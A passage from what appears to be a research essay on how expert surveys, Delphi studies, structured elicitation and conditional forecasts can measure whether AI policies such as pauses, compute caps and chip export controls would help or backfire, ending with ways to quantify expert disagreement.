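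AI Impacts argues that this kind of bias is small. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 85% of the people who looked at the questions answered at least one. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the extinction figure. The evidence is weaker for the pace question, where a shift of only a few points would change which side was larger.

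### Slower progress and a pause

Opposition to stopping AI research is much clearer. In a survey of 475 people for an AAAI panel, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In the same survey, 82% thought AGI developed by private companies should be under public control.

These respondents were not against regulation in general, since AAAI (2025) reports that 61% named it as a key strategy for making AI safe. However, respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and the exact percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety suggest that only about 160 people answered those questions. People who chose that topic may favour regulation more than the rest of the sample does.

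The 70% who opposed a pause could easily include people who would prefer somewhat slower progress. A pause "until safety mechanisms are in place" has no end date and doesn't require anyone to agree on when the mechanisms are good enough. An opponent might think such a pause would do harm, would be impossible to enforce, or would deny safety researchers the new models they need to make progress. The question did not separate these views, so it measured support for a pause rather than whether respondents thought one would help or harm.

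Interviews likewise found less support for strict limits than for lighter measures. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even so, the interviewees were split on whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers may not cross, while almost all favoured measures to make the companies' work more transparent.

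According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower AI development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. The paper proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they believe in and which remedies they find most promising. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, though perhaps some unexpected agreement between the two countries' experts. A survey that asked only for the most promising remedies would miss experts who think a popular remedy would backfire.

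### Why a delay could help or hurt

Supporters of a slowdown mostly want more time. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, under a verified agreement between the United States and China. Its supporters argue that this would give governments time to make policy and reduce the dangers of losing control of AI, concentration of power and sudden job losses.

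Opponents point to what the world loses by waiting, or to what happens when the waiting ends. Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, worried that a pause might become permanent, that it might increase the risk once it was lifted, or that humanity might get only one chance to use it. He also gave a simple way to compare the risks. Suppose AI built now has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and all other causes together add 0.1% a year until advanced AI removes them. Waiting ten years then costs about

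10 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point,

so the delay is worthwhile only if it brings the risk from AI below about 9%.

Whether a delay lowers total risk depends heavily on the other risks. Two experts might both think that ten more years would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 7%. If one puts the other risks at 0.1% a year, the delay lowers total risk by about two percentage points. If the other puts them at 0.5% a year, those risks add about five points over the ten years, and the delay raises total risk by about two. The experts would disagree about whether a slowdown helps even though they agree about the risk from AI, and a survey that asked only about AI risk would not explain their disagreement.

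Denkenberger's calculation came up in the discussion of a poll he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025. The poll shows what can go wrong with an open invitation, since it drew only 39 votes and each was worth about 2.6 percentage points. Voters placed themselves on a 21-point scale from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. In his summary, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab.

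The scale placed a pause triggered by mass unemployment one step beyond heavy regulation that would make AI progress very slow. A voter who wanted no restrictions unless unemployment passed 20% would therefore have looked more hostile to AI than one who wanted heavy regulation immediately. One commenter voted for moderate regulation, then realised that some of the conditional pauses further along the scale also appealed to them. Another wrote that he was the most pro-acceleration voter so far, which shows that people could see others' positions before voting. Denkenberger himself warned that the sample was tiny and could be badly biased.

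### What 4,000 researchers worry about

A much larger survey asked about AI's risks and benefits rather than its ideal speed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater.

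These figures give little guidance on policy, because someone can think that AI does more good than harm and still want strict rules to reduce the harm. O'Donovan and colleagues did ask whether it was important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups. Almost everyone agreed, but experts tend to agree with statements that don't require anyone to give anything up.

The researchers also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the replies into categories. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative dangers in AI safety research.

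It is consistent with the extinction estimates in Grace and colleagues' survey, because a person can have only one greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction but is certain that AI will flood the internet with false information may well name false information as their greatest worry.

About 4% named regulation, a category that included people who feared too little regulation, people who feared too much, and people who feared that governments would regulate badly. The total therefore does not show whether those respondents wanted more rules or fewer.

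AI Impacts and O'Donovan's team also disagree about whose survey is better. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as people with special access to the future and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts replies that the newer survey had a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, because they count everyone who started the questionnaire. The responses they analysed come to

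4,260 / 99,516 ≈ 4.3%

of the people they emailed. AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question, so the fairest comparison with its 15% lies somewhere between 4.3% and 7.6%. On either figure, more than nine in ten of the people invited are missing.

### Chips and computing power

One survey of economists did ask about benefit and backfire separately. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly polls a panel of leading American economists, put three statements to them about export controls and related measures:

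- Controls on advanced semiconductor technology will contribute substantially to maintaining American technological dominance in the industry over the next ten years.
- The same controls will substantially raise China's presence in the industry over that period.
- In ten years, historians will judge that America's current sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs in critical sectors substantially improved the welfare of the median American.

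After the Clark Center weighted the economists' answers by each expert's confidence, 57% were uncertain about the statement on American dominance, and more of the rest disagreed than agreed.

Separate statements let an economist say that export controls will have both effects, whereas a single question about whether the controls "work" would leave room for only one. For example, the United States might keep its lead while China, cut off from foreign suppliers, builds a larger chip industry than it would otherwise have had.

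The word "substantially" makes disagreement harder to interpret, though. An economist should disagree with the first statement whether they expect the controls to help American dominance slightly or to damage it. The panel also judged market position and American welfare, not the risk of an AI catastrophe. Someone who fears a race between the two countries could agree that the controls preserve America's lead and consider that a harm.

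The surveys of AI specialists by Rethink Priorities and by Schuett, Choi and colleagues did not separate benefit from harm in this way in their questions about monitoring chips or setting compute thresholds. Yet the feared harms are specific enough to put in a questionnaire. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible side effects of export controls as questions for research. Scarce chips might push Chinese developers to find more efficient algorithms. The controls might also alienate allies, antagonise China, hurt the American chip industry, and lead foreign companies to buy Chinese chips. If China built its own supply chain, the United States would lose the chance to put monitoring features into the chips Chinese developers use, which would undermine one of the measures strategists favoured in 2022.

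Supporters expect the controls to protect the American lead and, as Marsh argued, to give Beijing a reason to negotiate. The size of these effects is hard to judge. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* includes the argument that there is little or no empirical evidence on how controls might backfire. It offers two anecdotes instead. Huawei nearly collapsed after the first controls in 2019 but released a phone with advanced chips in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later produced competitive AI at a fraction of the usual computing cost. Neither case shows what would have happened without the controls, and both companies might have advanced even faster with unrestricted access to American technology.

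In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations report a survey of foreign policy experts that sheds some light on a forecast behind this dispute. Asked about AI and its governance in 2035, 46% of the 350 experts expected the ability to develop the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal think the first view rests on the belief that better AI will keep requiring more data and computing power, and the second on the belief that new methods or chips will make it cheaper.

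A government that controls chips can strongly influence who builds advanced AI, as long as building it takes enormous clusters of them. If the cost falls far enough, that influence weakens, but the damage to trade and diplomacy remains. Experts could therefore disagree about whether chip controls help or harm because they disagree about the future cost of AI. Brandt and Segal did not ask what respondents thought of the controls, so their survey can't show whether opinions about the controls are related to opinions about future cost.

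The experts also thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules on AI. If they are right, it matters more both to avoid antagonising China and to get it to negotiate, so the forecast alone isn't an argument for or against export controls.

### Campaigning in public

Guests at the 2026 summit on existential risks ranked advocacy among the fields most in need of resources, but AI researchers in general may have less sympathy for public alarm. Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 11% answered "almost entirely", 44% "to a large extent", 29% "somewhat", and 16% "not much" or "hardly at all". Answers were similar in 2022.

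Researchers who think the public is misinformed have reason to fear campaigns, since frightened voters might demand the wrong laws. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worried most about "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions". About 5% of respondents worried most about public misunderstanding of AI, and another 5% about hype.

But the question about misunderstandings did not cover whether campaigns help or hurt. A researcher could believe that most people misunderstand how AI might cause harm and still welcome the pressure they put on governments. The question also left "people's concerns" undefined, so one respondent might have thought of fears from science fiction, and another of the open letters that prominent AI researchers have signed.

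AI researchers and the British public also seem to have similar worries. When asked to choose from a list of possible harms, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues add that scientists have often blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed. They want researchers and the public to discuss the risks together, and think the current debate about extreme promises and threats may be putting people off.

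A campaign's demands matter at least as much as how well the public understands AI. If a campaign demands slower progress everywhere and succeeds, the 65% of researchers who did not choose "slower" in 2023 would presumably regard the result as harmful, or at best no improvement. Far more researchers would support a campaign against deepfakes or for more safety research. A single survey question about "AI advocacy" would combine opinions on all three kinds of campaign.

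More than 70% of the foreign policy experts said that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for policy change, according to Brandt and Segal. Someone who agrees might conclude that campaigning before an accident is mostly wasted, or that it is essential because governments in a crisis turn to proposals that already have supporters. Respondents were predicting when policy would change, and did not have to say whether campaigners would make the change better or worse.

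To find that out, a researcher would have to ask about specific tactics as well as demands. One expert may think that lobbying and peaceful marches would help to pass an AI safety law, but that blockading a company's offices would turn its staff against colleagues who argue for caution. Another may expect the blockade to make the marchers look moderate. Both could rate "public advocacy" at zero while expecting the blockade to have opposite effects.

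## Repeated rounds, interviews and conditional estimates

Most of the researchers described so far surveyed each expert only once, so an expert who had misread a question or never heard the best opposing argument could not revise their answer. Other researchers let experts answer again, interview them instead of using a questionnaire, or ask them for one forecast assuming a policy is adopted and another assuming it is not.

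### A Delphi study in three rounds

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study of 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

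1. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add reasons.
2. In October, the researchers showed them charts of the group's answers along with the written reasons, without names. The experts could then revise their ratings.
3. In November, the researchers repeated this with the results of the second round.

Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

Experts rated each risk's severity by spreading 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts"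 to address those risks.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%. The table shows four of the risks they judged most severe.

| Average chance of catastrophe, 2025–2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
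| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Races between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The fall from 18 risks to five depends on the threshold chosen. All 24 risks stayed above 5% even with mitigations, so a 5% threshold would have given a count of 24 in both scenarios. The drops in the table are therefore more informative than the count.

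Saeri and colleagues don't report how far answers moved between rounds, so it is hard to say what the second and third rounds added. They have put their data online, so another researcher could try to work it out. But an unchanged answer would be difficult to interpret, because the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance to save time, and someone in a hurry could leave them as they were.

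Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that feedback brings experts closer to agreement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of biological risk forecasts narrowed notably after respondents saw the results of a new trial and one another's forecasts. Since they saw both, the trial results may have caused most of the narrowing.

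### What the Delphi study left out

A government can't use the drops in the table to decide which policy to adopt. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured third-party audits and another a cap on computing power, and their estimates were averaged together. The word "cost-effective" also excludes most of the harm that critics of AI policy worry about, since a measure that backfires is not cost-effective.

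The researchers write that they did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones anyone should adopt, or how tractable each risk is. They also did not examine costs or side effects. They call for a separate Delphi study of mitigations, covering effectiveness and tractability.

On the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* less carefully presents three implications that "experts point to", including stronger controls and enforceable rules for developers. The panel rated risks, vulnerability and responsibility but never voted on whether any particular rule would help, although many of the paper's 188 authors were also panel members and presumably accept the paper's conclusions.

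A Delphi study of help and harm would also need a different test for consensus from the one Saeri and colleagues used for their ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. They required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median, with a majority on the median itself. If 64% of a panel said that a compute cap would have no net effect, 18% that it would be somewhat harmful and 18% that it would be somewhat beneficial, the panel would meet this test even though 36% of its members expect an effect and are evenly split on whether it would help or harm.

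### Discussion between two private estimates

In a Delphi study, experts usually communicate only through written comments. One of Saeri and colleagues' panellists asked in a comment whether "harm" meant an absolute amount or a comparison with a world without AI. A facilitator could have settled that quickly in a live discussion.

The IDEA protocol adds such a discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe how it works. It grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and its name stands for four steps:

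1. *Investigate.* A varied group of experts clarifies what the questions mean. Each expert then researches them and gives a private estimate.
2. *Discuss.* The experts see how their estimates compare. A facilitator helps them sort out different readings of the question and challenge one another's evidence.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert gives a second, final estimate in private.
4. *Aggregate.* The analyst combines the final estimates with a formula, such as an average.

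Experts who still disagree after the discussion give different final estimates, since the discussion is not meant to produce agreement. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background material until after the first estimates, because experts may anchor on any number in it.

Under the protocol, experts estimate a probability by giving the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess. They give the extremes first so that they consider evidence on both sides before settling on a figure. For other quantities, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. If an expert states 70% confidence for each of ten ranges, about seven should contain the true value.

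The four-question format suits help-or-harm questions. Suppose a researcher asks by how many percentage points a compute cap would change the risk of an AI catastrophe. One expert gives a best guess of −1 and a range from −3 to −0.5. Another gives the same best guess but a range from −3 to +2. Both would tick "somewhat beneficial" on an ordinary scale, so their answers would not show that the second expert is unsure whether the cap would reduce or increase the risk.

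Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and then two to six weeks for the answers, and they recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. They also want questions to be about facts rather than values, so "Would a compute cap be good?" would have to become a question about a measurable effect of the cap.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

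A plain average gives every expert the same weight. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke set out the *classical model*, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

1. The analyst mixes the real questions with test questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't.
2. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should see a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
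3. The analyst scores each expert on calibration, which is how well the true answers fit those percentages, and on information, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets a weight of zero.
5. The analyst uses the weights to combine the answers to the real questions.

The calibration score can penalize experts heavily. On 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about two true answers outside the range between their low and high estimates. Suppose an expert has eleven outside the range, five below it and six above. By Cooke's formula, a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 70,000 attempts, so this expert's answers to the real questions would get almost no weight.

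Such a test is useful only if it resembles the real task. Hemming and colleagues report that past performance on similar questions identified the most valuable experts in a forecasting tournament on world politics. An AI governance researcher could write test questions about chip sales, votes in legislatures, or how companies responded to earlier export controls. However, no one has measured the effect of a past compute cap on the risk of catastrophe, and experts who predict chip sales well may not be good at estimating that effect.

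Even fields with much more experience of these methods have not settled on one. Soares, Colson and colleagues found no prescriptive guidance for health care, so in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* they compared five protocols, including IDEA, Cooke's method and a modified Delphi.

### When a grant can have negative value

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) applied a similar sequence of estimates, discussion and new estimates to real funding decisions. Six researchers whose judgement he trusted compared the value of nine grants four years after Open Philanthropy made them.

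The researchers first estimated the value of the grants using two methods. In one, they compared pairs of grants, with judgments such as "grant A is 2 to 10 times as valuable as grant B". In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with one year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. After looking at both results, they gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour, then estimated again.

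Sempere was very surprised that the first two estimates often contradicted each other. In many cases, a person's 90% range for a grant from one method did not overlap with their range from the other. He had seen something similar in his earlier *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), where answers changed when he posed similar comparisons differently. If one expert's answers can vary this much with the method, some of the disagreement between experts in any survey must be noise.

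Some researchers judged a grant harmful and gave it a negative value, which caused a separate problem. Sempere had not considered this possibility and had planned to combine the estimates with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 4 and 9 is 6, but −4 and 9 have none, because −36 has no real square root. The negative values "wrought havoc" with the combined results. They also don't fit the phrase "times as valuable", since it makes little sense to call a good grant three times as valuable as a harmful one.

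After the discussion, the final estimates mostly agreed in the sense that their ranges overlapped, but this is a lenient test. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, one researcher's range ran from −16 to 54 and another's from 48 to 90. The ranges overlap, but only the first researcher thought the grant might have done harm. A third range, from 0.1 to 1,000, would overlap with almost any other estimate.

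Sempere considered the convergence weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers might have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. He suggested having a separate group estimate the same grants independently. The exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours of work in total, so a funder could repeat it for a few contested grants.

### Interviews about what could backfire

Numerical estimates are of little use until researchers know which harms to ask about. The research organisation FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024, based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, and how, and then asked, "Could this backfire in some way?" The interviewer also asked what big mistakes the AI safety community had made.

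Respondents did not agree on what the mistakes were. Some criticised support for the leading AI companies, which they thought had contributed to a race. Some thought that campaigning for a pause in AI development had been unhelpful. Others regretted that the community had ignored policy for so long. A survey that listed "engage with AI policy" as a single goal would not have shown that people can regret both the neglect of policy and the pause campaign, one of the best-known attempts to influence it.

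The interviews can't show how common these views are. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, changed the questions over time, and found that people understood them differently. If three people called the pause campaign a mistake, the other 14 may have disagreed or not thought to mention it. Many respondents criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute was available to reply.

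Interviews work best before a questionnaire. If an interviewee says that supporting careful companies speeds up the AI race, the researcher can ask a larger panel how likely that is and how much harm it would do.

### With and without a compute cap

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies. Decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because a forecast alone doesn't show how their own decisions would affect the outcome.

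A conditional estimate is a probability given on the assumption that something happens. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe without a compute cap and a 9% chance with one. The cap appears to help, by

10 − 9 = 1 percentage point.

A difference of one percentage point matters a great deal when the outcome is human extinction, but it is smaller than the rounding in most people's estimates. Someone who rounds to the nearest five would write "10%" for any belief between 7.5% and 12.5%. That person could think the cap lowers or raises the risk by four points and still give the same answer to both questions.

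Combining several experts' answers can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In this made-up panel, two of the three experts think the cap raises the risk, yet the median risk estimate is lower with the cap than without it.

| | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 6% |
| Second expert | 10% | 9% |
| Third expert | 20% | 21% |
| Median | 10% | 9% |

A researcher can avoid both problems by asking directly for the direction and size of the change, as in the earlier question about an advocacy campaign. The researcher should then report how many experts chose each direction, as well as the median change.

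### When adopting a policy is a sign of danger

A more serious problem with conditional questions is that the condition can itself be evidence about the risk. Suppose researchers ask experts, "How likely is a catastrophe if governments adopt a compute cap?" Governments are more likely to adopt a cap when AI has turned out to be dangerous, so experts who assume a cap have reason to think AI is more dangerous, and their answers don't isolate the cap's effect.

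In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, AI proves alarming in half and fairly mild in the other half. A cap would cut the risk by a tenth in every one.

| | Futures | Risk without a cap | Risk with a cap | Futures in which governments adopt a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves alarming | 50 | 18% | 16.2% | 40 |
| AI proves mild | 50 | 2% | 1.8% | 5 |

If no future had a cap, the average risk would be 10%, and if all of them had one it would be 9%. An expert who thinks only about the effect of the cap would give these two figures. But across the 45 futures in which governments do adopt a cap, the average risk is

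(40 × 16.2% + 5 × 1.8%) / 45 = 14.6%,

and across the 55 in which they don't, it is

(10 × 18% + 45 × 2%) / 55 ≈ 4.9%.

An expert who takes the "if" literally should therefore answer 14.6% with a cap and 4.9% without one. These answers make the cap appear to triple the risk, although it lowers the risk in every future.

The error can also go the other way. If only unusually competent governments would adopt a cap, and those governments would also handle other aspects of AI well, a useless cap could appear to help. And if some experts on a panel read the question literally while others estimate the cap's effect, they will seem to disagree about policy when they have only interpreted the question differently.

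The remedy is to make the adoption of the cap depend on something that carries no news about AI:

> In June 2028 the US Senate votes on a federal cap on the computing power used to train any one AI model. One senator's vote will decide it. In case A, the senator arrives in time and the cap becomes law. In case B, a storm delays the senator's flight, and no such cap becomes law before 2033. Until the storm, the two cases are identical, including how dangerous AI is and how worried people are about it.
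>
> 1. In which case is AI more likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity before 2100, or is there no difference?
> 2. How likely is that outcome in each case?

Because of the storm, the difference between the two answers is an estimate of the cap's effect. Experts may still infer from the close vote that AI must be fairly alarming, but that applies equally to both cases. The answers describe a cap that nearly passed in 2028, and a cap that a government imposed tomorrow might have a different effect.

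The question holds only the past fixed. If experts also had to assume the same AI capabilities in 2033, their estimates would exclude the main way a compute cap is supposed to work.

### Recent conditional forecasts

The closest match to this design comes from biosecurity. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median answers from the experts:

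- 0.3% with no special assumptions
- 1.25% if AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus
- 0.4% if AI has done so, but AI companies have safeguards against misuse and the law requires makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders

The second and third questions assume the same dangerous capability, so respondents can infer little from the safeguards about how dangerous AI has become. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is also large enough to remain after some rounding. But the final figure covers all the safeguards together, so it can't show how much each contributes. It also can't show whether a law that stopped AI from acquiring the capability would have been better, because the question assumes AI already has it.

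The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts are conditional on how fast AI progresses rather than on policy. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

Slowing AI down by law would not necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths, and assuming that it would is the same mistake as reading the compute cap question literally. Progress might be slow because the technology hits a technical barrier, which could also make AI less dangerous. A law would not create that barrier and might have side effects of its own. The forecasters did write that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, so part of the gap between the two figures probably does reflect the effect of speed, but the figures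 can't show how large that part is.

The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is a forecast of whether governments will act, so someone who thinks such a restriction would be harmful could give the same answer as someone who wants one.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked separately about the effects of policies and support for them. Their respondents included economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with a strong record. For each of six policies, respondents estimated how much it would change American GDP and the share of adults in the labour force, once under their own expectations for AI and once assuming rapid progress. Then they said whether they supported the policy. Among the economists,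 72% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, and 14% supported a job guarantee.

If a survey asks about a policy's effects and support for it separately, an economist can forecast that a job guarantee would reduce GDP and still support it because it would help the people it employs. The same approach would suit a compute cap or a pause, with experts forecasting the risk of catastrophe instead of GDP. An expert could then say that a cap would slightly lower the risk but still oppose it because of the power it would give governments.

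## Measuring disagreement and finding its causes

If ten experts all answer that a compute cap would have no net effect (0), their average is 0. The average is also 0 if five answer "very harmful" (−2) and five answer "very beneficial" (+2). A funder who sees only the average can't distinguish a policy that everyone expects to have no net effect from one that half the panel expects to be very harmful.

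### Reading the spread of answers

The table compares five made-up panels of ten experts. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. Balance is the number of experts on the smaller side of zero divided by the number on the larger side. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) compares balance with four other measures.

| Answers | Average | Share "harmful" | Interquartile range | Standard deviation | Balance |
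|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | none |
| Five at −2, five at +2 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Two at each of the five points | 0 | 40% | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Two at −2, eight at +1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Five at 0, five at +2 | 1 | 0% | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The interquartile range doesn't reflect a minority smaller than a quarter of the panel. If eight of ten experts give the same rating and the other two expect serious harm, the range is 0, the same as if all ten agreed. The standard deviation reflects those two ratings, but it doesn't show whether experts disagree about the direction of the effect. It is 1 when five experts answer 0 and five answer +2, and also when five answer −1 and five answer +1, but only the second group disagrees about whether the cap would help or harm.

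The standard deviation can even fall as a panel divides into camps. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) points out this flaw in the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If a quarter of a panel answers −2, half answers 0 and a quarter answers +2, the standard deviation is 1.4. If half the panel then moves to −1 and the other half to +1, the standard deviation drops to 1, although the share who expect harm has doubled from 25% to 50%.

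Political scientists have developed measures of polarisation, but most of them measure something else. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) defines polarisation as the least effort needed to bring everyone to one position. In its simplest form, this is the average distance between people's answers and the median. That distance is 1 point for the panel in the last row of the table, where nobody expects harm, but only 0.6 for the panel in which two experts expect serious harm. The paper also offers versions that give small groups less weight, and one of these closely matched how sixty polarisation researchers had ranked fifteen hypothetical sets of opinions. Giving small groups less weight is a drawback for a funder worried about backfire, because the two dissenters may have noticed something the others missed.

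Other measures have their own problems with short scales and small panels:

- Van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement runs from −1, when half the answers lie at each end of the scale, to +1, when all are the same. Five experts at −1 and five at +1 score +0.17, which counts as mild agreement.
- The measure in *A new metric of consensus for Likert scales* (2018) ignores the order of the answers. It gives 61% consensus to a panel divided equally between −2 and +2, the same as to one divided between +1 and +2.
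- The bimodality coefficient, which researchers use to detect two peaks, often mistakes a lopsided single peak for two, as Di Martino and colleagues found. If 12 of 20 experts answer +2, five answer +1, two answer 0 and one answers −1, it comes to 0.61. Anything above about 0.55 suggests two camps. It also tends to come out too high in small samples, according to *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021).
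- Hartigan's dip test, another test for more than one peak, picks up the gaps between the points of a coarse scale as well as any real division. For that reason, *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) does not use it to rank countries.

Balance suits a help-or-harm question better because the question is about which side of zero people are on. But balance leaves out the neutral answers and how strong the other answers are. Eight experts at 0, one at −1 and one at +1 have a balance of 1, the same as a group split evenly between the extremes.

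A five-point scale leaves little need for a single index, because a researcher can report how many experts chose each answer. The share who expect harm can come first, followed by the shares who expect benefit, expect no effect or don't know. The "don't know" share should be reported separately because leaving those experts out changes all the other shares. Suppose 16 of 40 experts expect benefit, four expect harm, four expect no effect and 16 don't know. The share who expect benefit is 67% if only experts with an opinion are counted, but 40% if all are counted, which is the same as the share who don't know.

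### Doubt within experts and dispute between them

Even the full set of answers can't show how sure each expert is. A researcher can also ask for the probability that a policy would help, but the average would be 55% whether ten experts all said 55% or five said 95% and five said 15%.

Statisticians can separate the doubt within experts from the disagreement between them. If the experts' average probability for a yes-or-no outcome is *p*, the total uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*). When each expert has equal weight, this total equals the experts' average doubt plus their disagreement. An expert who gives a probability of *q* has a doubt of *q* × (1 − *q*), and the disagreement is the variance of the experts' probabilities.

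| Panel | Doubt within experts | Disagreement between experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 55% | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Five at 95%, five at 15% | 0.0875 | 0.16 | 0.2475 |

In the divided panel, about 65% of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. A researcher can ask each side what it knows or assumes that the other doesn't, and may find a claim that somebody could check. The ten experts at 55% already agree, so reducing their uncertainty requires new evidence or a redesigned policy with less potential for harm.

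On a verbal scale, though, those ten would look like a success. All of them could tick "somewhat beneficial", so every measure of spread would be zero, and a summary could truthfully report unanimous support. Yet each of them sees a 45% chance of net harm. If the possible benefit and harm are both 100 units, the expected value is

(0.55 × 100) − (0.45 × 100) = 10 units,

a tenth of what a reader who took the unanimous support for certainty would expect. Cotra's poll, in which "positive" could mean 55%, leaves open how much of this doubt lay behind its 25 favourable verdicts.

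### Tracing a dispute to its cause

Experts can disagree about a compute cap for at least five reasons, and each calls for its own test.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the question | One expert pictures an American cap, another a worldwide one | Ask each expert to describe the cap, settle the wording, and ask again |
| Facts | How much computing power Chinese developers already have | Ask for the figure, show everyone the best evidence, and ask again |
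| Forecasts | When AGI will arrive, or whether China will adopt a matching cap | Ask about the cap's effect if the forecast comes true and if it doesn't |
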